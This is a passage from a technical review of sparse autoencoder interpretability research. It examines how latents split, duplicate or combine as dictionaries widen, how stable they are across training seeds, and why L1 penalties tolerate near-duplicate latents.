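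Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the 768-latent SAE. One fires on the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE. On text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 22% higher than on other text, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so the novel latents closed about half of the gap, although they did so by making more latents active at once.

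Random variation between training runs can't account for a 43% share of novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. The larger SAE has 879 reconstruction latents, and the smaller SAE has only 768 latents for them to correspond to, so at least 111 are surplus. If nearly all of the smaller SAE's latents have a counterpart, most of the growth went into novel latents. But the smaller SAE has only as many latents as the activations have dimensions, so it probably misses a lot that a wider one would already include.

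*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports the same test across a wider gap, from 65,536 latents into 4,096. With BatchTopK SAEs, 73.8% of the larger SAE's latents were novel. The share was 33.8% with a training method that makes latents at the start of the list reconstruct the activation before later ones can contribute. Since changing the training method can halve the share, the number of novel latents is not a direct count of the concepts the smaller SAE missed. Even with BatchTopK, up to 26% of the larger SAE's latents overlapped with the smaller SAE. That is about 17,000 latents, or four for every latent in the smaller SAE, so there could be many cases of both splitting and duplication.

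### Splits, copies and combinations

Stitching compares each latent in the larger SAE with the smaller SAE, not with the other latents in its own dictionary. It would classify two exact copies of the smaller SAE's mathematics latent as reconstruction latents, and it would classify an algebra latent and a geometry latent the same way. Novel latents can also include copies. If the larger SAE had two copies of a chess notation latent, each would reduce the error when added alone to the smaller SAE, so both would count as novel.

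The swaps provide some evidence about which case is more common. Replacing one latent with two copies that always fire together raises L0, because two latents are now active instead of one, whereas replacing it with latents for two sub-concepts that never occur together leaves L0 unchanged. Leask and colleagues found that swapping in latents from the larger SAE almost always lowered L0, so copies that fire together are unlikely to be common in these SAEs. The swaps provide less evidence about copies that fire at different times, because those would leave L0 unchanged.

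A single swap usually raised the reconstruction error, probably because the incoming latents had been trained to work with the rest of their own SAE. A complete transition added the novel latents first and then made the swaps, and both steps improved reconstruction on average. This let Leask and colleagues move gradually from the smallest SAE to one with 12,288 latents.

L0 should fall if the larger SAE combines concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Small, where some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller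 SAE. If concepts only split, as in a tree, each of these latents would have a single parent in the smaller SAE.

Combinations of concepts can look like either novel latents or near-duplicates. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and equally strong, a blue-square latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold for a reconstruction latent. A latent that combines three such concepts has a cosine of 0.58 with each and would fall below the threshold, even though the smaller SAE has all three. Some of the 657 novel latents may be such combinations. Combinations can also be close to one another if they share most of their concepts. Two latents that each combine ten such concepts and share nine of them have a cosine of 0.9.

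One case in GPT-2 Small looks more like duplication. Shi and colleagues describe a position attribute with only two values, which the model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. At least ten latents represent it between them. Each fires on a small, mostly separate set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. This kind of split gives a reader no finer concepts to add to the inventory. The latents could still differ in a way that is hard to describe, and Shi and colleagues see the case as a reason to test whether they affect the model differently.

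### Breaking decoder directions into shared parts

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of combinations more directly by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. They call this a meta-SAE. It treats each decoder vector as an ordinary SAE treats an activation:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $b$ is a fixed offset, and each $m_j$ is the dictionary direction of a meta-latent, which is a hidden unit of the meta-SAE. Most of the strengths $a_{ij}$ are zero, so each latent is a sum of a few meta-latents.

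The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 Small SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby included meta-latents for sports, Ireland, and words that start with R. The meta-latents therefore represent spelling as well as meaning, as one would expect if a latent's decoder vector collects everything the model represents about a word.

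To check whether meta-latents describe the latents they make up, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 sampled latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so the test does not show whether meta-latents can distinguish Einstein from another German physicist.

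The meta-latents also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar width, then retraining the meta-SAE's encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse. The ordinary SAE was trained on activations and the meta-SAE on a large SAE's decoder, so their similarity supports the view that many latents in the large SAE combine concepts that a small one already represents.

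The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, however. The other 45% includes what is specific to each latent and shared parts that the meta-SAE did not capture. Ignoring the fixed offset, two average latents with exactly the same meta-latents would have a cosine of only about 0.55 if the unexplained parts of their directions were perpendicular. To reach 0.9, those parts would need a cosine of about 0.78 with each other. A meta-SAE can therefore identify families of related latents, but determining whether two members of a family are duplicates also requires comparing the parts it leaves out.

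If the latents of a large SAE combine shared parts, an even larger SAE might separate those parts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts this for families with one parent concept and two children, where the parent is present whenever either child is and the children never occur together. In the paper's model, a small SAE has one latent for the whole family. A medium SAE has a latent for each combination of parent and child, but none for the parent alone. A sufficiently large SAE has one latent for the parent and one for what is specific to each child. If the theory is right, splitting occurs only at middle widths, and the largest SAEs should have fewer near-duplicates. In a medium SAE, the latents for the two combinations share the parent's direction and can be almost parallel, as the sibling formula in the previous section shows, while the separated child directions in a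 larger SAE need not be similar. The proof depends on assumptions about how often parents and children occur together, and the theory does not determine how wide an SAE for a real language model would have to be to separate them.

### Would different starting weights give the same latents?

An SAE's final latents depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets those weights. For two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on activations from Pythia-160M, they paired the latents one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder vectors and once using the encoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this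 measure, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

When Paulo and Belrose varied only the number of latents, wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents. They conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, whereas one would expect them to converge if larger dictionaries were approaching a single correct list of concepts. Longer training improved the agreement between runs, but later work still found unstable latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of the latents still reappeared in almost no other run.

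In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds and estimated that latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most latents came back in either nearly every run or almost none. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule with three seeds for Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

| Comparison | Language model | Width | What counts as recurring | Share of latents |
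|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Equal widths | Decoder cosine above 0.7 in another SAE | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other SAEs | 52% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same counterpart by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
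| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same counterpart by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 30% |

The results differ between rows because of the counting rules and training methods as well as the widths. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while the other rows are for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two designs at about the same L0. They found that 81% of latents reappeared in nearly every run with the L1 penalty, compared with 52% with TopK. But the TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better, explaining 89% of the variance compared with 83%. The 2026 studies cover more seeds and longer training, but the models they use (GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2) are small and fairly old.

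Few of the latents that fail to recur in another SAE are surplus copies. If one SAE has two copies of a mathematics latent and another has only one, a method that gives every latent a different counterpart would leave one copy without a good match, while a method that picks the nearest direction would match both. Paulo and Belrose tried both methods and found essentially the same share of latents in common. Gerasimov and colleagues also got nearly identical results from the two. These results do not show that duplication is rare, because if both SAEs had two copies, either method would match them all.

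### Is a split that does not recur a fact about the model?

If a mathematics latent splits into algebra and geometry in one run but not in the next, the language model may still distinguish the two. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and different runs may use them for different real concepts. Paulo and Belrose found some support for this in latents from one SAE that had no counterpart in another. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its firing well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

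A good explanation of a latent is weak evidence that the model uses the concept, though. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some latents still got high explanation scores, but very few recurred across seeds. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check earlier on their one-layer model and found latents that fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognizable contexts, such as computer code.

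Another possibility is that the model represents something real in a region of the activation space and each SAE divides that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that rarely recurred were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and that these dimensions were similar from run to run. They reproduced the effect with artificial 32-dimensional data made from 80 directions spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs found the 80 directions in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane is really present in this data, but the particular latents that cover it depend partly on chance during training. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

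Unstable latents also have less effect on the language model's predictions. They fire on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often respond to word fragments or punctuation. To account for this difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the next-token predictions.

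Lim and colleagues found that latents with closer neighbors in the same SAE were more likely to recur. They measured closeness by averaging each latent's cosines with its ten nearest neighbors. When they compared a latent that recurred with one that did not, the recurring one had the higher average about 82% of the time. They had expected the opposite. If unstable latents were mainly arbitrary slices of a shared concept, one might expect them to be most common where a dictionary has many similar directions.

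The recurring latents also fired on the same text. The median correlation between the activations of a latent and its counterpart in another run was 0.90, rising to 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary. The median correlation between a latent and its nearest neighbor in the same SAE was at most 0.03. So two similar latents in one dictionary fired on different tokens, and another run divided the tokens in almost the same way. Randomly dividing one concept between copies would not produce this agreement, so it is good evidence that many closely spaced latents follow distinctions already present in the activations.

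The finding may not extend to the closest pairs, because these dictionaries had almost no near-duplicates. All the runs also received the data in the same order, which may have encouraged them to split concepts in the same places. Even a split that recurs in every run can come from the training method. In the example of colors and shapes, every run could produce a blue-square latent because one active latent would then replace two, even if the network represents only blue and square. Lim and colleagues note that matching activations cannot show that two latents play the same role in the model's computation, and that researchers would have to intervene on the latents to find out.

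## How often do trained dictionaries contain near-duplicates?

Near-duplicates are uncommon in most dictionaries with published counts. TopK SAEs have almost none at high thresholds, SAEs with an L1 penalty have more, and a few unusual designs have thousands. At fixed L0, wider L1 dictionaries usually had a larger share of near-duplicates, though not at every sparsity level. Researchers used thresholds from 0.6 to 0.97, and some included dead latents, so comparing their counts takes some care.

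### Close neighbors in Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope is a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, trained with an L0 penalty. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) measured nearest-neighbor cosines in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for signs of tiling, which would give many latents a neighbor with a cosine close to 1.

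They found few such latents. Nearest neighbors were much closer than random directions would be, but only some of the SAEs had a noticeable group above 0.97. These groups contained between 10 and 100 latents, and 100 latents is about 0.04% of a dictionary of 262,144.

Michaud and colleagues then examined one of these groups, in an SAE with about 262,000 latents and an average L0 of 121. They ran the SAE on more than 250 million tokens and found that the nearest neighbor of each latent in the group was dead, so these pairs are not working duplicates. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, a live latent and its dead neighbor both exceed the threshold, so a group of 100 latents may contain only about 50 live ones.

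The live latents in the group were also unusual, since many fire on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they wonder whether the model represents digits and letters on a continuous shape that the SAE once tiled with latents, and whether training killed one latent of a pair to lower L0 when the two came too close. A dead latent receives little or no training signal, so its decoder vector would stay near its partner's. One could test this by checking, in copies of the SAE saved during training, whether both latents in a pair once fired.

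This check covers one dictionary and one very high threshold. Most other counts would include pairs at 0.9 or 0.95, and both latents in those pairs could still be alive.

### An L1 dictionary for an image model

Michaud and colleagues got a different result from an SAE they trained on activations from the mixed3b layer of Inception-v1, an image-recognition network. The SAE had 7,680 latents, 16 times the number of dimensions in the activations, and was trained with an L1 sparsity penalty. A "meaningful fraction" of its latents had a very high cosine similarity with their nearest neighbor. The researchers plot the distribution but don't give a number for this fraction.

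These neighbors might be a sign of tiling, but Michaud and colleagues point out that they could also be copies, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. They don't report checking this SAE for dead neighbors or comparing when the similar latents fire, so the result doesn't favor either explanation. It also can't show that the L1 penalty caused the difference from Gemma Scope, because the two cases also differ in network, kind of data and width.

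### L1 and TopK at the same width and sparsity

Choi and colleagues made a closer comparison when they tested their own method against six types of SAE. They trained all of them on the same 768-dimensional activations from the next-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, with three random seeds for each combination of three widths and three L0 levels. The table shows the average number of duplicated latents and their share of the dictionary for two of the SAE types. These are the clustering counts described in the second section, averaged over four thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

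| Target L0 | Width | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 36 (1.2%) | 1 (0.03%) |
| 32 | 6,144 | 73 (1.2%) | 4 (0.07%) |
| 32 | 12,288 | 109 (0.9%) | 4 (0.03%) |
| 64 | 3,072 | 23 (0.7%) | 0 |
| 64 | 6,144 | 76 (1.2%) | 4 (0.07%) |
| 64 | 12,288 | 181 (1.5%) | 16 (0.13%) |
| 128 | 3,072 | 12 (0.4%) | 1 (0.03%) |
| 128 | 6,144 | 47 (0.8%) | 3 (0.05%) |
| 128 | 12,288 | 168 (1.4%) | 12 (0.10%) |

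The ReLU SAEs had at least ten times as many duplicated latents as the TopK SAEs in every row. BatchTopK SAEs, which are not in the table, never had more than four duplicated latents. The network, data and width are the same within each row, so this comparison is much better evidence than the contrast between Gemma Scope and Inception that the training method matters.

The TopK and ReLU SAEs still differ in more than the sparsity penalty. The TopK SAEs had an additional loss term that trains inactive latents to explain the remaining error, which gives spare latents a use other than duplication. The ReLU SAEs also matched the target L0 only approximately. For example, at the widest setting, their L0 was 29 for a target of 32.

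These averages over four thresholds also limit the count at each threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of duplicated latents, so the count at 0.9 can't be higher than the average. This method would therefore mark at most 1.5% of latents at 0.9 in any of the ReLU SAEs and at most 0.13% in any of the TopK SAEs. The TopK limit is consistent with Mudide and colleagues, who found a share of about zero above 0.9 in TopK SAEs with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. At 0.6, the count could be up to four times the average, or about 6% of latents in the ReLU SAE with the most duplicates.

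A TopK SAE can still contain pairs that a lower threshold would include, such as Zhang and Wang's article and possessive latents, which have a cosine of 0.74.

CLIP may also be a favorable case for L1. Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment on another image model, DINOv2, and on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Averaged over the four models and nine settings, about 6% of the latents in ReLU SAEs were dead or duplicated, compared with about 1% in TopK SAEs. Only 1% of the ReLU latents for CLIP were dead or duplicated, so the average for the other three models must have been about 8%. Choi and colleagues mention duplicates as a particular problem of ReLU SAEs and dead latents as a problem of TopK SAEs in some settings, which suggests that much of that 8% is duplicates.

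### Does the share grow with width?

A larger dictionary could have more near-duplicates because it has more latents, so the share of latents that are duplicated is a better measure than the count. In the ReLU SAEs for CLIP, the trend depended on L0. Between the narrowest and the widest dictionary, the share doubled at an L0 of 64 and more than tripled at 128. At 32, the number of duplicated latents tripled but the width quadrupled, so the share fell slightly. The TopK numbers are too small to show much of a trend, although the two highest are both at the largest width.

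Instead of holding L0 fixed, a researcher could increase it in proportion to the width, so that the same fraction of the dictionary is active on each input. When the SAE grows from 3,072 latents with an L0 of 32 to 12,288 with an L0 of 128, the ReLU share rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%. Two papers could therefore report different effects of width because they treated L0 differently.

Incomplete training may also have affected the trend. Every SAE for CLIP was trained on the same 1.2 million images for one pass, regardless of width. At an L0 of 32, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs was 0.74 for the narrowest ReLU SAEs but only 0.33 for the widest. One possible reason for this low agreement is that the widest SAEs had not finished training. If copies converge slowly to the same direction, longer training might have produced more near-duplicates.

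Choi and colleagues also counted the latents in a narrow dictionary that have two or more counterparts in a wide one. They compared SAEs with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 32 with SAEs four times as wide and an L0 of 128. They included only latents that recurred across seeds, and counterparts had to meet a cosine threshold of 0.7. Depending on the model, between 12% and 37% of the ReLU latents had at least two counterparts, and the shares for TopK were much lower. These counterparts need not be near-duplicates of each other, because two directions can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be nearly perpendicular. In dictionaries from Choi and colleagues' own method, 45% to 55% of latents had at least two counterparts, even though these dictionaries contained almost no near-duplicates. A wider dictionary can therefore represent a narrow dictionary's concept in more detail without adding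 near-duplicates.

None of this extends to the widths used for larger models. The widest SAE in the comparison has 12,288 latents. Michaud and colleagues give a single range for Gemma Scope rather than a count for each width at a fixed L0. Mudide and colleagues counted near-duplicates at only one width, and Zhang and Wang's main results combine SAEs with from about 4,000 to 128,000 latents. The two newest studies, both from 2026, include newly trained dictionaries, but neither provides a controlled width sweep up to hundreds of thousands of latents. Extending a trend from 12,288 latents to 262,144 would be risky, let alone to 34 million.

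### Designs that produce many near-duplicates

Near-duplicates are much more common in some designs. In the Switch SAEs of Mudide and colleagues, 5% to 10% of latents had a neighbor above 0.9, and separate experts often have to learn the same concept. The share was higher with more experts and lower at larger values of L0. When 128 experts divide 24,576 latents, each expert has only 192, and any concept that is common everywhere takes up one latent in every expert.

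Mudide and colleagues compared all pairs of experts in a Switch SAE with 16 experts and an L0 of 64. The experts had specialized to some extent, since some had little in common with most of the others, but some pairs were very similar. A two-dimensional map of the encoder vectors from another Switch SAE, with about 65,000 latents and eight experts, showed tight groups of latents from different experts. Latents with similar encoders respond to the same features of an activation, so which one fires depends mostly on which expert received the activation. These similar encoders are stronger evidence of duplication than similar decoder directions alone.

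Mudide and colleagues estimate that strict duplicates reduce the capacity of a Switch SAE by up to 10%. If 10% of latents are duplicates and they come in pairs, the loss would be only 5%, because merging a pair frees one of its two latents. If each duplicated concept has a copy in all 16 experts, merging the copies would free 15 of the 16 latents, and the loss would be close to 10%.

The share of duplicated latents grows most clearly with width in a design called MP-SAE. It replaces the encoder's single pass with matching pursuit, which picks the latent that best explains the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. On CLIP, Choi and colleagues counted 275 duplicated latents out of 3,072 (9%), 983 out of 6,144 (16%) and 2,623 out of 12,288 (21%). The counts are identical at all three levels of L0 because the number of iterations changed only at test time, not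 during training.

Choi and colleagues found even more duplicated latents in a stripped-down version of their own method. This version keeps only the sparse coding, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each input, and it uses an L1 penalty, as a ReLU SAE does. With 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 116 on CLIP, it had 9,270 duplicated latents (75% of the dictionary), compared with 168 for a ReLU SAE of the same width and L0. The two methods differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that an ordinary encoder greatly limits duplication under an L1 penalty.

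On Pythia-160M, the same stripped-down method left 9,767 latents dead and 2,144 duplicated. The duplicated latents make up 17% of the dictionary but 85% of the latents that were still alive. This extreme case shows why anyone reporting a duplication rate needs to state whether the denominator includes dead latents.

Both problems were reduced by adding a step that re-estimates the values of the active latents without the L1 penalty, after the method has chosen which latents are active. The duplicated share was then 45% on CLIP and 26% on Pythia-160M, and there were no dead latents. The remaining copies made separate runs look more alike. On CLIP, removing the surplus copies at a threshold of 0.6 deleted 41% of the latents and lowered the average cosine between matched latents from 0.85 to 0.78. High agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence of a good dictionary if many of its latents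 are copies.

Duplicate counts can vary widely even within a single design. The iSAE, a TopK variant whose latents can take negative values, had 1,589 duplicated latents at an L0 of 32 but only 11 at an L0 of 64, both on CLIP with a width of 12,288. Training at an L0 of 32 may have gone badly, since it also left 2,517 latents dead.

### Which latents have near-duplicates?

A small share of near-duplicates matters more if they are among the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang tested whether they are in more than 600 SAEs of seven types. They ranked the latents by average share of the total activation and counted each latent's near-duplicates at their main threshold of 0.7.

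In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average live latent (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74), and 71.5% of SAEs showed the pattern to some degree. This ratio doesn't measure how common near-duplicates are overall.

Zhang and Wang also report absolute numbers for the highest-ranked latents in ReLU SAEs. On average, 26.1% of the top ten latents had a near-duplicate in the top quarter, and the top ten contained 4.7 near-duplicate pairs. The SAEs must differ widely, because if two or three of the top ten latents had near-duplicates in every SAE, they could form at most three pairs. An average of 4.7 is possible only if some SAEs have many more, and ten mutually similar latents would make 45. The same pattern appears in the top 100, where 20.5% of latents had near-duplicates and there were 296 pairs on average, although 20 or 21 latents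 can form only about 200. Some ReLU SAEs must therefore have large clusters of almost parallel directions among their most active latents.

Duplicates in Switch SAEs may also be more common among latents that fire often. A language model used written explanations of latents to predict where they fire. It recognized a larger share of true firings for Switch SAEs than for TopK SAEs of the same width, but it also predicted more false ones. Mudide and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Switch SAEs duplicate frequent concepts, which are easier to detect and to predict by mistake.

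Counting latents can therefore understate the importance of near-duplicates. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, which had thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. One near-duplicate pair among those ten could matter more to someone analyzing the model than a hundred pairs that almost never fire.

### Counts when the true concepts are known

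Researchers choose the concepts and their directions in artificial data, so they can rule out the possibility that two near-duplicates are separate sub-concepts. Choi and colleagues generated activations from 3,072 to 12,288 concepts, each with a random direction in 768 dimensions, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were concepts. Random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a near-duplicate pair cannot accurately represent two different concepts.

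In the easiest setting, with 3,072 equally common concepts, the ReLU SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.98 but still had ten duplicated latents, compared with one for the TopK SAEs. Across all 16 settings, which varied the number of concepts and how unevenly they occurred, the counts ranged from 1 to 66 for ReLU and from 0 to 2 for TopK. The highest share of duplicated ReLU latents was 1.8%. Training with an L1 penalty can therefore produce near-duplicates even when the data contain no sub-concepts or continuous variation. These experiments don't test the effect of surplus width, because the number of concepts always grew with the dictionary.

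Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions. Each concept had its own random direction and normally appeared in one of every 32 samples. In some settings, certain concepts could appear only when a parent concept was also present. The SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty. In the main experiment, 180 SAEs had 256 latents, the same as the number of concepts, and 20 had 512.

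Plascencia calls a concept "split" if at least two live latents each have a cosine of 0.95 or more with its direction. Two such latents must have a cosine of at least 0.80 with each other. Because the concept is a single direction with no finer parts, this would count as duplication in the sense used so far, not splitting. None of the 180 SAEs with 256 latents had a duplicated concept, but 5 of the 20 with 512 latents did. The result was similar in a larger set of 3,300 runs, which used a faster training procedure and also included SAEs with 128 latents. Only SAEs with 512 latents had duplicated concepts, and in any one setting at most 30% of runs had them.

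Plascencia also looked for merges and found none in either set of runs. A merge in that study is one live latent that blends two concepts, so the absence of merges gives no information about how often two latents represent the same concept.

The SAEs recovered too few concepts to establish that surplus latents cause duplication, although the results seem to show this. With 256 latents and otherwise the same settings as the wider SAEs, they had a good match for fewer than one of the 256 concepts per run on average, compared with about nine with 512 latents. An SAE can't have two accurate latents for a concept it hasn't learned, so wider SAEs had more chances to meet the criterion. The test would also miss two copies of an inaccurate direction, and most of the learned directions were inaccurate. In the SAEs with 512 latents, the median cosine between a concept and its closest latent was 0.71.

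These SAEs were also far less sparse than the data. Those with 512 latents used about 120 of them on a typical sample, which contained only about six concepts. Training for twice as long in one of the other settings barely changed how well the SAEs recovered the concepts. A better test of surplus width would start with SAEs that recover nearly all the known concepts, such as those in Choi and colleagues' easiest setting, and then double the number of latents without changing the data.

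## What does the training objective gain from a second, similar latent?

Two decoder directions are almost never close together by chance, so if a dictionary contains near-duplicates, training either created them or didn't remove them. An exact copy of a latent doesn't lower the training loss, though it may not raise it either. A latent with a slightly different direction can lower the loss, even when the SAE already has a direction for every concept.

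### Two latents with the same direction

Suppose a latent with decoder direction $d$ has activation $a$ on some input, and we replace it with two latents that have the same direction. If their activations are $ta$ and $(1-t)a$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1, together they contribute $ta\,d + (1-t)a\,d = a\,d$. This is what the single latent contributed, so the reconstruction error is the same for every $t$.

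| Arrangement | Contribution | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | $a\,d$ | $a$ | 1 |
| Two copies that fire together | $a\,d$ | $a$ | 2 |
| Two copies that take turns | $a\,d$ | $a$ | 1 |

An ordinary ReLU SAE can easily produce the second row. The first copy has the original encoder vector and bias scaled by $t$, and the second has them scaled by $1-t$. Both fire on the same inputs as the original, and their activations add up to the original's. Under an L1 penalty, the loss is the same for every $t$, so it does not push training to merge the copies or pull them apart.

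A limit on L0 changes this for copies that fire together. In a TopK SAE with $k = 32$, the pair uses two of the 32 active latents on every input where it fires, leaving 30 for everything else. With an L0 penalty, as in a JumpReLU SAE, the second active latent adds directly to the loss. Copies that fire on different inputs avoid both problems. They need different encoders, but the split of inputs between them can be arbitrary.

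A copy also takes up a place in the dictionary that a latent for a missing concept could use. Training can't easily turn the copy into that latent, though, because a latent learns only from inputs on which it fires. A second mathematics latent gets no signal from chess notation, even if the SAE has no chess latent.

L1 SAEs can therefore keep both kinds of copies without increasing the loss, while TopK SAEs can do so only for copies that activate on different inputs. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that ReLU SAEs have more duplicated latents.

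### Duplicated latents in crosscoders

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation and then looked for the duplicate latents it allows. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the activations of two language models at once, in this case Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model, and the L1 penalty multiplies the activation by the sum of their lengths.

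If both models represent a concept along the same direction, one shared latent can reconstruct it in both. Two latents can do the same, one for each model, if each has a zero decoder vector for the other model. With an activation of 3 and nonzero decoder vectors of length 1, the sparsity penalty is $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$ for the shared latent and $3 + 3 = 6$ for the two separate latents. The reconstructions are also identical, but L0 is 1 with the shared latent and 2 with the separate ones.

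The researchers trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, both with an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model. The researchers found 109 pairs of one such latent and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. They found no such pairs in the BatchTopK crosscoder, even though they searched a wider set of possible partners there. This is what the arithmetic predicts, but the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, which would have formed only four or five pairs at the L1 crosscoder's rate.

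Many of the 109 pairs may not be duplicates. Minder and colleagues checked how often one latent was strongly active while its partner was weakly active or inactive, and found that 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. They suggest that when two latents are never active together, both models encode a concept in the same way but use it in different situations. The pairs that are active together are closer to the copies that add nothing to the loss in the arithmetic.

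The result supports the arithmetic for L1, but it doesn't show how often copies occur in an SAE for a single model, because the two directions in each pair belong to different models. The tie also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty used the length of the two decoder vectors joined end to end, it would be $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2, for the shared latent and still 6 for the separate latents.

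Minder and colleagues also show that a limit on L0 can favor more latents with the same direction. Suppose a concept is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one. Two latents, one for each model, can cover every case, but both have to fire when the concept is active in both models. If a third, shared latent handles those inputs, only one latent fires at a time. The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, but the one with three latents has a lower L0.

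### Why a mixed direction costs less

The same saving is available within a single model. Suppose an activation contains a parent concept with strength 1 and a child concept with strength 0.3, along perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$. For example, $p$ could represent mathematics, and $c$ could represent what distinguishes algebra from other mathematics. An SAE with one latent for $p$ and one for $c$ reconstructs the activation with two active latents and an L1 of $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$.

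A single latent can do the same if it points along $p + 0.3c$. Its activation is the length of that vector, $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$, or about 1.044. The reconstruction is just as accurate, L1 is 20% lower, and only one latent is active. The cosine between the mixed direction and the parent direction is $1/1.044$, or 0.958, so the parent and mixture latents are near-duplicates at most thresholds.

The same calculation works for any child strength $r$. The sparsity penalty is $1 + r$ for the two separate latents and $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ for the mixed latent. The mixed latent's penalty is smaller for the same reason that the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined.

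| Child strength, $r$ | L1 with two latents | L1 with a mixed latent | Cosine of mixed direction with parent | Squared error if the SAE ignores the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.958 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

Mixed coding doesn't need a wider dictionary than separate coding. With one parent and ten children that never occur with each other, separate coding takes eleven latents. Mixed coding also takes eleven, one for the parent alone and one for each parent-child pair. If the parent never occurs alone, mixed coding needs only ten.

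A wider dictionary is necessary when concepts combine freely, as colors and shapes do in Leask and colleagues' example. This is one reason mixing can increase with width.

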